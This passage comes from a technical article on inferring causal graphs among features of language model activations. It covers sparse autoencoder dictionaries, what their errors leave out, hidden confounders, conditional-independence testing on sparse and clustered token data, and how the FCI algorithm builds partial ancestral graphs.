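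Meherab and colleagues instead averaged activations over each prompt. For a fixed text this preserves layer order, but it makes prompt length a common cause of the averages. If two SAE latents each activate on exactly one token per prompt, always at strength 1, both averages equal one divided by the number of tokens, so they are perfectly correlated across prompts of different lengths. Sums avoid this problem, but longer prompts raise the sums of all features that recur throughout a text.

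Averaging over model-generated text can also create cycles. Each generated token becomes an input to the next forward pass, so a layer-10 feature at one token can influence a layer-5 feature at a later token. The two features' averages can then affect each other, which an acyclic graph cannot represent.

### Probes, SAE latents and dictionary width

A researcher who relies on probes has to guess the common causes in advance to label them. SAE latents require no such guess, but some features have no latent of their own, and absorption and hedging distort the readings of others. Probes can help check an SAE's dictionary, because if a probe can read a concept from the SAE error term, the dictionary has missed at least part of that concept.

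How much an SAE misses depends on its width. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 SAE latents. They inserted SAE latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a procedure called stitching. An inserted SAE latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already present. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified an SAE latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

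In the dictionary with 1,536 SAE latents, 657 (43%) had no close match in the one with 768. Random variation between training runs explains little of this mismatch, because 94% of SAE latents had a match when the two dictionaries were the same size. One of the unmatched SAE latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding the unmatched SAE latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its mean squared error by almost 10%.

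Other SAEs are less stable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier work in which two training runs of a standard SAE, differing only in their random starting weights, sometimes shared as few as 30% of their SAE latents. Song and colleagues measure stability by pairing the latents of two dictionaries one to one and averaging the pairs' cosine similarities. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80 on language model activations. A researcher can run the same comparison before learning a graph, since edges between latents are unlikely to be worth interpreting if the latents disappear on retraining.

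A wider dictionary omits less, but its SAE latents may combine several features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 SAE latents. It decomposed the SAE latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people. To illustrate the cause, they describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six SAE latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, because then only one has to be active at a time instead of two.

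Using the nine combinations as nodes would obscure the causal structure. Suppose that colour and shape are independent and all combinations are equally common. With six SAE latents, only the three pairs of colours and the three pairs of shapes are dependent. The nine combinations are mutually exclusive, so all 36 pairs have a correlation of −0.125. The graph no longer shows that colour and shape are independent, and it has no node for "blue", which may be a common cause of many later features.

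Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that best suits the task. Another option is to restrict the training data. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models using only medical text. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature such a domain requires. They base this conclusion on how little variance remains unexplained, but low unexplained variance is weak evidence that no confounder is missing.

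### Which features to keep

Even a small dictionary usually has too many SAE latents for a graph-learning algorithm, so researchers keep a subset. The simplest rule is to keep those that are active most often, as Meherab and colleagues did. But frequency is only one part of a feature's ability to confound. If an omitted feature is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and raises two measured features by $a$ and $b$ when active, it adds

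$$ab\,p(1-p)$$

to their covariance. A feature that is active on half of the inputs and raises both by 1 adds 0.25. One that is active on 1% of inputs and raises both by 10 adds 0.99, but a frequency rule would drop it first.

Another rule keeps the features that most affect the model's output. Marks and colleagues use pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", along with a score $m$, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is

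$$m(x \mid do(a = a')) - m(x),$$

where $x$ is the first prompt and $a'$ is the value of $a$ on the second. Gradients give an approximate value for all nodes at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. The approximation is poor in the earliest layers, so in practice Marks and colleagues average gradients over ten intermediate values. They then average each node's effect over the dataset and discard the nodes with small effects.

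This rule suits the aim of explaining a particular behaviour, but it can discard a confounder. Suppose U raises B and C by the same amount and the output depends only on B − C. U then has no effect on the output, so the rule drops it, even though U makes B and C correlated.

To search for confounders directly, a researcher could use the same approximation with the measured features in place of the output. One backward pass from B would estimate the effect of every earlier SAE latent on B, and another from C would do the same for C. An SAE latent with a large effect on both is a likely common cause and should have a node in the graph. Sixty measured features would require about sixty backward passes per input, far fewer than the interventions needed to test each latent in a large dictionary separately. The search cannot find confounders that the dictionary doesn't represent, so the researcher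 also has to examine what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Measuring the remainder

The simplest measure of what an SAE misses is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(h - \hat h)}{\operatorname{Var}(h)},$$

with variances summed over the dimensions of $h$. Another approach, which *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) uses to define a substitute for the original model, is to feed the reconstruction $\hat h$ into the rest of the network in place of $h$. O'Neill and colleagues give the standard score for how well the model then predicts text:

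$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L(\hat h) - L(h)}{L(0) - L(h)},$$

where $L$ is the model's average loss with the given vector in place, and $L(0)$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation.

High scores on this measure can be misleading because its baseline replaces a layer with zeros, which badly damages the model. The narrowest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained recovered 91.5% of the loss, and the widest recovered 98.0%. If zeros raised the loss by 10 nats, recovering 98% would still leave an increase of 0.2 nats, which would lower the geometric mean of the correct token's probability by 18%. With the layer's average activation as the baseline instead of zeros, the same two dictionaries recovered 87.6% and 97.0%.

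Published values of both measures are usually computed using the whole dictionary. A graph over 64 of 256 SAE latents also omits the other 192, so the researcher should rebuild $\hat h$ from only the 64 and recompute both measures.

The SAE error term is partly predictable from the activation vector $h$, so it isn't just random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regression to predict the error vector from $h$ in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The regression explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A second regression, which predicted only the squared length of the error, explained 70% to 95%.

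Engels and colleagues use the first regression to split the error into linear and nonlinear parts. In the middle layers, wider dictionaries had less linear error, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same at fixed sparsity. They therefore attribute the linear error that widening removes to missing features that a wider dictionary could learn. Extrapolating these trends, they expect some linear error to remain even in very wide dictionaries.

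The nonlinear part of the error seems to contain fewer missing features. An SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, and both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so a researcher who wants to exclude hidden confounders can't ignore either. The medical SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained later left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear, as one would expect if specialised training recovers missing features but does little about nonlinear error.

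Engels and colleagues could explain at most about 10% of the error in layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it. The error can therefore depend on measured features as well as influence later ones, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the independent noise of a standard structural causal model.

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't determine which SAE latents the dictionary contains. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that vary along a single direction $v$. One of its constructions uses two directions tilted away from $v$ by the same angle on opposite sides,

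$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u,$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. When both SAE latents are equally active, their components along $u$ cancel and the reconstruction is exact. A second dictionary can do the same with a different perpendicular direction. If $\theta$ is 80 degrees, no direction in one dictionary has a cosine similarity above about 0.03 in size with any direction in the other, yet both have zero error. A graph learned from either would have an edge between two SAE latents that always activate together, although the network has only one feature.

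### Small remainders and large confounders

An SAE can explain nearly all the variance in a layer and still omit a serious confounder. Let $e = h - \hat h$ be the SAE error term, with covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$. If two later features B and C respond to it linearly with weights $w_B$ and $w_C$, it contributes

$$w_B^\top \Sigma_e\, w_C$$

to their covariance. The fraction of variance unexplained depends only on the total variance of $e$, and not on whether B and C read the directions that contain it.

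Suppose a layer has 1,024 dimensions, each with variance 1, and its SAE perfectly reconstructs everything except one feature U, which also has variance 1. The SAE leaves 0.1% of the variance unexplained. But if B and C add U to their other inputs, as in the four-feature example, their correlation is still 1/3, and a DAG learner still draws the same false arrows. Conversely, a dictionary could leave 20% of the variance unexplained without causing any false arrows, if no measured feature depends on the missing part.

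The loss measure can also miss a confounder. It averages over many tokens, so an omitted feature that matters in only a few contexts barely changes it. The feature's effects on B and C may also cancel in the output. Estimating $w_B^\top \Sigma_e\, w_C$ directly for each pair of measured features is more informative. This is possible because the error term can be read on every input and gradients give approximate weights.

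### Keeping the remainder as a node

A researcher can include the SAE error term in the graph instead of discarding it. Marks and colleagues estimate indirect effects for error terms in the same way as for SAE latents. In their tests on subject–verb agreement, circuits of about 100 nodes, including error nodes, accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and circuits of about 500 did so for Gemma 2 2B. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited the performance that any circuit could recover. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

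However, the error terms alone weren't enough to produce the behaviour. Deleting just a few nodes from a circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error term left in place.

Ameisen and colleagues also use error nodes in their attribution graphs. The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active transcoder features and the possible outputs. Each edge is a direct linear effect with attention patterns held fixed. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes direct effects from error nodes in the same way. With the errors included, the graph always reproduces the model's output on its prompt, however poor the dictionary is. Without the errors, the largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on only about half of the test prompts.

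To measure how much influence comes from error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1. They then follow all paths back from the output to the tokens and error nodes where the influence on it starts. For one example prompt, 61% of the influence started at tokens and 39% at error nodes with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% and 63% with ordinary transcoders. The cross-layer transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, so on this prompt the errors had far more influence than their size would suggest.

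A more lenient score, completeness, measures the share of direct input to the most influential nodes that does not come from errors. The two designs scored nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. The stricter score is lower because error enters at every step of a path. If 20% of each node's input is error, a path of $n$ steps keeps $0.8^n$ of its influence. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. At 20% and 22% error per step, paths of these lengths would keep about 60% and 40% of their influence, close to the reported 61% and 37%. This rough calculation suggests that the cross-layer design helps mainly by shortening paths.

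An error node can represent a common cause that would otherwise be hidden. If it affects both B and C, the graph can account for their correlation without an arrow from B to C. But error nodes in attribution graphs have no incoming edges, although the actual errors depend on earlier layers. If one omitted feature in layer 5 contributed to the errors in layers 8 and 10, the graph would show these errors as unrelated and still omit their common cause.

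A more basic objection is that an error node is a large, uninterpreted vector, whereas an SAE latent is a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their error nodes are high-dimensional and coarse-grained, and that this makes comparisons with circuits of neurons unfair. In GPT-2 Medium, one error node at one position would contain 1,024 numbers. Arrows from that node to B and C don't establish that B and C share a cause, because each may depend on a separate, independent part of the vector. Conditioning on the whole vector is also impractical with small datasets, because a regression on 1,024 error coordinates can fit any outcome perfectly when there are only 300 examples.

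The researcher can reduce the vector to its contributions to the measured features, $w_B^\top e$ and $w_C^\top e$. If the two are uncorrelated across inputs, the error term adds nothing to the covariance of B and C through this route, at least to a linear approximation. If they are correlated, something in the error is probably confounding B and C, but the researcher can't tell from this calculation what it represents.

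Interpreting the other nodes can be difficult too. Udell replicated the algorithm of Marks and colleagues on GPT-2 Small and examined the SAE latent with the largest effect on each of five prompts. Only two of these latents matched the token the model predicted. One promoted closing parentheses after "Copyright (C", and the other promoted "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". Udell traced back from these two and found mostly latents with no clear meaning, along with one for casual exclamations. The two prompts have little in common, but two of the three strongest upstream latents were the same for both.

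Udell concludes that SAEs trained separately on each layer cannot be combined into full explanations, and that cross-layer dictionaries are probably necessary. Five prompts are too few to establish this, and the most influential SAE latent may not be representative of the whole circuit. But the case reveals a limitation of the completeness score, which counts influence through any dictionary feature as explained, whether or not anyone knows what that feature represents.

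## Testing independence between network activations

PC and similar algorithms build a graph by running many conditional-independence tests, each of which decides whether two features are independent given some set of others. The null hypothesis is that features X and Y are independent given the conditioning set Z, written $X \perp Y \mid Z$. The test measures how strongly X and Y still vary together in the sample after accounting for Z. It then computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below a chosen level α, often 0.05, the test rejects independence and the algorithm keeps the edge between X and Y. Otherwise, the algorithm deletes the edge.

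PC and FCI treat a lack of evidence for dependence as evidence of independence. A false positive leaves a false edge in the graph, while a missed dependence removes a true one. Averin and colleagues note that a missed dependence can also cause errors elsewhere in the graph, because both algorithms use the conditioning set that led them to remove an edge when they orient other edges.

Testing many pairs also produces false positives. Sixty features form 1,770 pairs, and if every pair were independent, about 88 would still test as dependent at the 5% level. Most implementations don't correct for this and treat the significance level α as a tuning parameter. Researchers can instead use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to limit the expected share of false discoveries, even when the tests depend on one another.

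### The main tests

The fastest common test uses the partial correlation. Fisher's z test computes

$$z = \sqrt{n - |Z| - 3}\;\operatorname{arctanh}(\hat\rho_{XY\cdot Z}),$$

where $n$ is the number of independent inputs and $|Z|$ is the number of conditioning features. It rejects independence at the 5% level if $z$ is beyond ±1.96. In the four-feature example, where the researcher omitted U, A and C had a partial correlation of −0.25 given B. With 300 inputs, this gives $z = -4.4$, a clear rejection.

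Zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence if the features are jointly Gaussian, but activations rarely are. An SAE latent, for example, is zero on most tokens. Suppose Z is a standard normal variable, and X and Y are each max(Z, 0) plus independent noise of variance 1. X and Y are independent given Z, but their partial correlation is 0.08 because it removes only the linear effect of Z. With 10,000 inputs, that is eight standard errors from zero, so the algorithm keeps a false edge between X and Y.

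A chi-squared test instead records only whether each feature is active. For every combination of values in Z, it makes a two-by-two table of X and Y, and compares the observed counts with those expected under independence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}.$$

Zero is a natural cut-off for an SAE latent, so researchers don't have to choose bin boundaries as they do for other continuous variables. But the test doesn't use how strongly a feature is active, so conditioning on that feature can leave false edges, as in the earlier chain example.

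Regression-based tests can handle curved relationships. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proposes predicting X from Z and Y from Z with any suitable regression method, then testing whether the prediction errors have zero covariance. This test, the generalised covariance measure (GCM), is valid for large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors in estimating the conditional averages shrinks faster than $1/n$. With 10,000 inputs and variables of variance 1, both mean squared errors should therefore be well below 0.01.

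The GCM can miss a dependence that changes sign. If two features promote each other in English text and suppress each other equally in French text, their average covariance given the language is zero. *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (2012) introduced the kernel conditional independence test (KCI), which can detect such patterns. It compares many nonlinear functions of X, Y and Z at once, using a matrix of similarities between all pairs of inputs.

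| Test | Main assumption | Cost of one test |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's z | Gaussian variables with linear relationships | About $\lvert Z\rvert^3$ operations, once the covariances are available |
| Chi-squared | Categories, with enough inputs in each cell | Proportional to $n$ |
| GCM | Accurate regressions of X and Y on Z | Two regressions |
| KCI | Smooth relationships and accurate regressions | Proportional to $n^3$ |

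Doubling the sample multiplies KCI's cost by eight. Averin and colleagues describe approximations, RCIT and RCoT, whose cost grows roughly in proportion to $n$.

Every conditional independence test relies on some assumptions. Shah and Peters prove that if Z is continuous and a test keeps its false-positive rate below α for every possible conditionally independent distribution, its chance of detecting any real dependence is also at most α. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two variables that are independent given Z but that any realistic test would find dependent, because both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of Z.

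Ordinary regression errors are a bigger problem in practice. In one simulation by He and colleagues, a kernel test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 21%. If the regressions stay equally inaccurate while the test sample grows, a false rejection becomes almost certain. This happens to Fisher's z because of the bend at zero, which a straight line can't fit however much data there is. Tuning the kernel for power can raise the false-positive rate further by selecting a kernel that detects the regression error.

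*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) introduces a newer alternative that accumulates evidence as data arrive. This suits neural networks because researchers can easily generate more data. On benchmarks from He and colleagues, the test controlled false positives reasonably well, while competing sequential tests had too many false positives, low power, or both.

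### Sparse activations

Suppose two SAE latents are each active on 1% of 10,000 independent tokens. If the latents are independent, we expect both to be active on $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$ token. The count would still be zero about 37% of the time, so a test would find no significant dependence even between two latents that are never active together. The algorithm would therefore miss the negative dependence that feature absorption creates.

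Positive dependence is also hard to detect. A one-sided exact test at the 5% level rejects independence only if there are at least four joint activations. If the latents are active together twice as often as expected by chance, the test detects the dependence about 14% of the time. The chi-squared approximation rejects at three, but its false-positive rate is about 8%. Detecting a doubling 80% of the time requires roughly 100,000 independent tokens, or about ten million if each latent is active on only 0.1% of tokens.

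Conditioning splits the few joint activations across more tables. If Z is a third independent latent that is active on 1% of tokens, the table for Z-active tokens covers only 100 tokens, with an expected 0.01 joint activations. Conditioning on five binary features produces 32 tables and raises the chi-squared value needed for significance from 3.8 to 46.2. The effective sample size for Fisher's z falls by only one per conditioning feature, so that test may be preferable here even though it assumes linearity.

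Keeping only tokens on which at least one of the two latents is active saves computation but introduces selection bias. In this example, it leaves about 199 tokens, on which the latents' on-off states have a correlation of −0.99, although they are independent in the full data. Keeping only correct answers introduces the same bias.

### Tokens from the same prompt

The usual formulas assume independent inputs, but tokens in one prompt share a topic, a language and often an author. If each prompt contributes $m$ tokens, and the quantity being averaged has correlation $r$ between tokens of the same prompt, the effective sample size is

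$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With 100 tokens per prompt and $r = 0.1$, the denominator is 10.9, so 10,000 tokens carry about as much information as 900 independent ones. A test that assumes the tokens are independent has a standard error 3.3 times too small, and rejects true independence between activations about 55% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

For a test of correlation, $r$ is the within-prompt correlation of the product of the two features' deviations from their averages. If the features are independent of each other, $r$ equals the product of their own within-prompt correlations. Two features with within-prompt correlations of about 0.32 would therefore give $r = 0.1$. If both correlations are 0.1, $r$ is 0.01 and the effective sample size is about 5,000, but the false-positive rate is still about 16%. The problem is worst for features that may stay active throughout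 a prompt, such as those that represent its language.

Longer prompts help little. At $r = 0.1$, lengthening each of the 100 prompts from 100 to 1,000 tokens raises the effective sample size only from about 920 to 990. Taking one token from each of 10,000 prompts gives 10,000 independent observations, provided the prompts are independent. Prompts that share a template are not independent, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) suggests treating them as a cluster to relax the independence assumption in its own analysis.

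### Very large samples

With a million independent inputs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.002 is statistically significant even though it explains only four millionths of the variance. With ten million inputs, the correlation of about 0.001 from the earlier example of random overlap is almost three standard errors from zero.

A large study therefore needs an effect-size threshold as well as a significance level. For example, a researcher might keep an edge only if the confidence interval for the partial correlation lies entirely above 0.05 or entirely below −0.05. Such a threshold also removes weak but real connections. The guarantee that PC recovers the right graph already depends on a similar cut-off. According to *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019), the guarantee requires strong faithfulness, which means the partial correlations between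 connected variables must exceed a value of order $\sqrt{\log p / n}$ for $p$ variables. With 60 features and 10,000 inputs, this is about 0.02, ignoring constants.

Correlation is also an awkward measure of effect size for sparse latents. If two latents are each active on 1% of tokens, a correlation of only 0.05 means they are active together six times as often as they would be by chance. The ratio of observed to expected joint activations is easier to interpret.

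### Copied features

Exact copies of a feature cause errors that more data can't fix. Suppose layer 8 contains an exact copy, B′, of a layer-5 feature B, and a layer-10 feature C is computed from B′, so the causal graph is B → B′ → C. PC finds that B and C are independent given B′ and correctly removes the edge between them. But B determines B′, so B′ and C are also independent given B, and PC wrongly removes the B′–C edge too. This leaves C connected to neither feature, although it depends on both. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes the same failure for any variable that is a function of its parent.

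Faithfulness fails here because of the arrow from B′ to C. FCI also assumes faithfulness, so allowing for hidden causes doesn't help. FCI would delete both edges too, and would not replace them with a bidirected edge.

*Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey and Spirtes, 2012) splits faithfulness into an assumption about which edges exist and one about how to orient them. Its conservative version of PC checks the orientation assumption but relies on the edge assumption, which copies violate. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) describes ACPC, an extension designed to handle some violations of this kind.

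In practice, other features usually add some variation to a copy. Suppose B has variance 1, B′ is B plus independent variation of variance $v$, and C is B′ plus noise of variance 1. The partial correlation between B′ and C given B is then $\sqrt{v/(1+v)}$. If $v = 0.0001$, this is 0.01, and a test on 10,000 inputs misses the dependence about 83% of the time. A test on a million inputs would detect it, but an effect-size threshold of 0.05 would still remove the edge. If B and B′ are instead measured with separate errors, conditioning on either removes only part of the dependence, and the algorithm may keep both edges.

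Deterministic relations also arise without copies. If a probe outputs probabilities for three languages that add up to 1, any two determine the third. If the conditioning set contained the complete layer-5 activations at every token position, including the SAE error terms, it would determine every later feature, so all later features would be independent given that set. Adding variables to remove hidden confounders can therefore eventually break faithfulness, because independence tests rely on variation from the omitted parts of the network.

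The simplest way to handle a copy is to merge it with the original. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that faithfulness can fail among nearly indistinguishable variables but hold once they are grouped into one vector variable. A node that combines B and B′ remains dependent on C, so the graph keeps the edge, though it no longer shows which copy feeds into C.

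Alternatively, the researcher can drop B′ and keep the earliest reading, which leaves the indirect arrow B → C. High pairwise correlations identify copies but miss relations among three or more features. If those relations are linear, the researcher can find them by regressing each feature on all the others and checking for features with almost no unexplained variance.

Algorithms designed for deterministic relations handle some of them better than copies. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai et al., 2024) proposes DGES, which finds groups of deterministically related variables and then searches around them for the best-scoring graph. Its guarantee holds only if all the graphs that fit the data with the fewest edges belong to the true graph's equivalence class. This condition can hold when one feature is the sum of two others, because the graph needs only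 one arrow from the sum instead of two from its parts. It fails when B′ is a copy of B, because B → B′ → C and B′ ← B → C fit equally well with two arrows each. Layer order allows both graphs, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

DGES also assumes causal sufficiency. By default, its implementation in causal-learn skips the final exact search and flags a deterministic relation only if a ratio of eigenvalues of the covariance matrix is below one millionth. For the near-copy with $v = 0.0001$, the smaller eigenvalue is about 25 millionths of the larger, so the default settings would probably not flag it.

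*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) allows for hidden confounders and deterministic relations in linear models. The method requires each effect to contain at least one independent source of variation that its direct cause lacks. An exact copy has none, so the researcher must still merge or drop copies first.

### A testing procedure

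After removing duplicates, the researcher should sample by prompt, either taking one random token from each or treating each prompt's tokens as a single unit in every later step. If the features are sparse, the researcher can use a pilot sample to estimate how many joint activations to expect for each pair. If the expected count is near 1, the researcher should collect more data or mark the pair as undecided instead of independent.

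The next step is to check the test on data where independence is certain. For an unconditional test, the researcher repeatedly shuffles Y across prompts and reruns the test after each shuffle. A valid test should give a significant result at the 5% level in about 50 of 1,000 shuffles, give or take 14. Each shuffle must move a prompt's values as a block, which is easiest if the prompts have equal length. Shuffling individual tokens destroys the dependence within prompts, so a test with a true false-positive rate of 55% could still pass this check.

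Conditional tests need a different shuffle, because shuffling Y itself across prompts also breaks its relationship with Z and makes the check too easy. The researcher can instead predict Y from Z, shuffle only the prediction errors across prompts, and add them back to the predictions. The new Y depends on Z but has no other connection to X. The prediction model should be more flexible than the one inside the test. If both are linear, the check can't reveal false positives caused by a bend at zero.

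Finally, the researcher can repeat the whole analysis on bootstrap samples, which draw prompts at random with replacement, and record how often each edge appears. Bootstrap samples contain duplicate prompts, which violate the test's assumption that prompts are independent. As a result, an independent pair tests as dependent in about 17% of bootstrap samples on average, instead of 5%. Drawing half of the prompts without replacement avoids this but reduces the test's power.

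An edge that appears in nearly every sample is unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts the researcher drew, but it may still be false. With enough prompts, the edge between B and C in the four-feature example would appear almost every time, because U is missing from every sample.

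## Learning a graph that allows for hidden causes

In the four-feature example, where an omitted U drives both B and C, no DAG over A, B, C and D implies exactly the independences in the data. A and C are independent, so the A-B and B-C edges must both point into B. B and D are also independent, so the B-C and C-D edges must both point into C. The edge between B and C would have to point both ways, which a DAG does not allow. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2012) uses the same structure to make this point. Describing such data requires a graph whose edges can represent hidden common causes.

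### Reading an ancestral graph

In an ancestral graph, every edge has a mark at each end, usually a tail or an arrowhead. The edge X → Y has a tail at X and an arrowhead at Y, while X ↔ Y has two arrowheads. A tail at X means that X is an ancestor of Y, so some path along the arrows leads from X to Y in the full causal graph, which includes the omitted features. An arrowhead at X means that X is not an ancestor of Y.

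The graph cannot contain a directed cycle, or a bidirected edge between a feature and one of its ancestors. The second is ruled out because X ↔ Y means that neither feature is an ancestor of the other. Ancestral graphs can also contain undirected edges, which represent selection bias.

M-separation extends d-separation to these graphs. It uses the same rule for blocking a path, but a bidirected edge has an arrowhead at each end, so both B and C are colliders in A → B ↔ C ← D. The graph therefore implies that A and C are independent, and that conditioning on B makes them dependent, as in the data.

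An ancestral graph is maximal if, for every pair of features without an edge, some set of the others m-separates them. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012) notes that adding bidirected edges can make any ancestral graph maximal. Every causal graph with omitted features corresponds to exactly one maximal ancestral graph (MAG) over the measured ones. This MAG joins two features if no set of the other measured features makes them independent, and ancestry determines the mark at each end of the edge. In the four-feature example, the MAG is A → B ↔ C ← D.

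Maathuis and Colombo (2015) emphasise in *A generalized back-door criterion* that an arrow in a MAG doesn't imply a direct effect. Suppose that "vous" (B) does promote French quotation marks (C), and that U still drives both. A formal tone (A) now affects C, but only through B. Even so, no set of measured features separates A from C. The path A → B → C is open unless the researcher conditions on B, but conditioning on B opens the path A → B ← U → C. The MAG therefore contains the arrow A → C, although the network has no direct connection from A to C.

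The arrow B → C in this MAG is correct, but it doesn't show that U also affects both features. A MAG allows only one edge per pair, and since B is an ancestor of C, that edge must have a tail at B. A directed edge is visible if the graph's structure rules out a hidden confounder of its two ends. In the simplest case, B → C is visible if a third feature E has an edge with an arrowhead at B and no edge to C. If a hidden feature affected both B and C, conditioning on B would connect E to C through that feature, and not conditioning on B would leave them connected through B. No conditioning set would then separate E from C, so the MAG would have an edge between them. In the modified example, A has an edge to C, so B → C is not visible.

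*Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020) proves that, even in graphs that may contain cycles, a visible edge rules out a bidirected edge between the same two variables. This result could be useful for features averaged over generated text, which can affect each other in both directions.

Several MAGs often imply the same independences, so data alone can't determine which is correct. A partial ancestral graph, or PAG, shows the marks that all these MAGs share and puts a circle where they differ. If there is no selection bias, its edges have the following meanings, which agree with a table in *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (2025).

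| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X influences Y, perhaps through other features. A hidden feature may also influence both, unless the edge is visible. |
| X ↔ Y | Neither influences the other, and they share a hidden cause. |
| X o→ Y | Y does not influence X. Either X influences Y, or they share a hidden cause, or both. |
| X o–o Y | One influences the other, or they share a hidden cause, or both. |
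| No edge | Some set of measured features makes X and Y independent. |

### How FCI works

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) learns a PAG from conditional-independence tests. It starts like PC, with an edge between every pair of features and a circle at both ends of each edge. It then tests each pair for independence, first without conditioning and then conditioning on larger and larger sets of features adjacent to either one. If a pair tests as independent, FCI deletes the edge and stores the conditioning set.

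With enough data from the four-feature example, FCI removes the edges A–C, A–D and B–D after testing without conditioning. The pairs A–B, B–C and C–D remain dependent no matter which features FCI conditions on. The correlation between B and C rises from 0.33 to 0.41 given A, because A explains part of B's variation that is unrelated to U.

Next, FCI looks for colliders. It examines each triple of features in which the middle one has an edge to both outer ones, but the outer two share no edge. If the stored set that separated the outer two doesn't contain the middle feature, FCI puts an arrowhead at the middle feature on both edges. A and C were independent without conditioning on B, so B is a collider between them. For the same reason, C is a collider between B and D.

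FCI must keep searching for independences at this stage, where PC would stop. Under causal sufficiency, if two features have no edge in the true graph, the neighbours of one of them always include a set that separates them. With hidden causes, the neighbours may not include such a set. In an example from Colombo and colleagues, two variables become independent only given a set of three others, one of which is adjacent to neither.

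FCI therefore computes a Possible-D-SEP set for each feature X. This set contains every feature that can be reached from X along a path on which each intermediate feature is either a collider or part of a triangle with its two neighbours on the path. FCI then retests the remaining edges, conditioning on all subsets of these sets. In the four-feature example, both B and C are colliders, so the Possible-D-SEP set for A contains B, C and D. These tests add five new combinations of pair and conditioning set, none of which removes an edge. For example, B and C have a partial correlation of 0.5 given both A and D.

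FCI then resets all the marks to circles, repeats the collider step on the final set of edges, and applies ten orientation rules to replace as many circles as possible. The first rule applies when an edge from A has an arrowhead at B, B also has an edge to C, and the triple A, B, C is not a collider. The edge between B and C must then have a tail at B, because an arrowhead there would create a collider.

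For the four-feature example, the result is

$$A \;\circ\!\!\rightarrow B \leftrightarrow C \leftarrow\!\!\circ\; D.$$

This correctly indicates that neither B nor C influences the other and something omitted influences both. The circle at A remains because a hidden cause of A and B would produce the same independences as a direct effect of A on B. Colombo and colleagues cite a proof that FCI's rules are complete, so any remaining circle is a tail in some MAG with the same independences and an arrowhead in another.

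PC finds the same two colliders, so it puts contradictory arrowheads on the edge between B and C. If the researcher had omitted D as well as U, PC would return A → B ← C. This is a valid DAG, and the only sign of a problem would be that C comes from a later layer than B. Given the same three features, FCI returns A o→ B ←o C, which allows for hidden causes on both edges.

FCI can also show that an edge is free of hidden confounding. Suppose that two independent features, A and E, affect B, that B affects C, and that no omitted feature affects more than one of them. A and E are independent without conditioning on B, so B is a collider between them and both edges have an arrowhead at B. A and C are dependent but become independent given B, so B is not a collider between A and C. FCI's first orientation rule therefore orients the edge between B and C as B → C. This edge is visible, meaning free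 of hidden confounding, because A has an edge into B and none to C.

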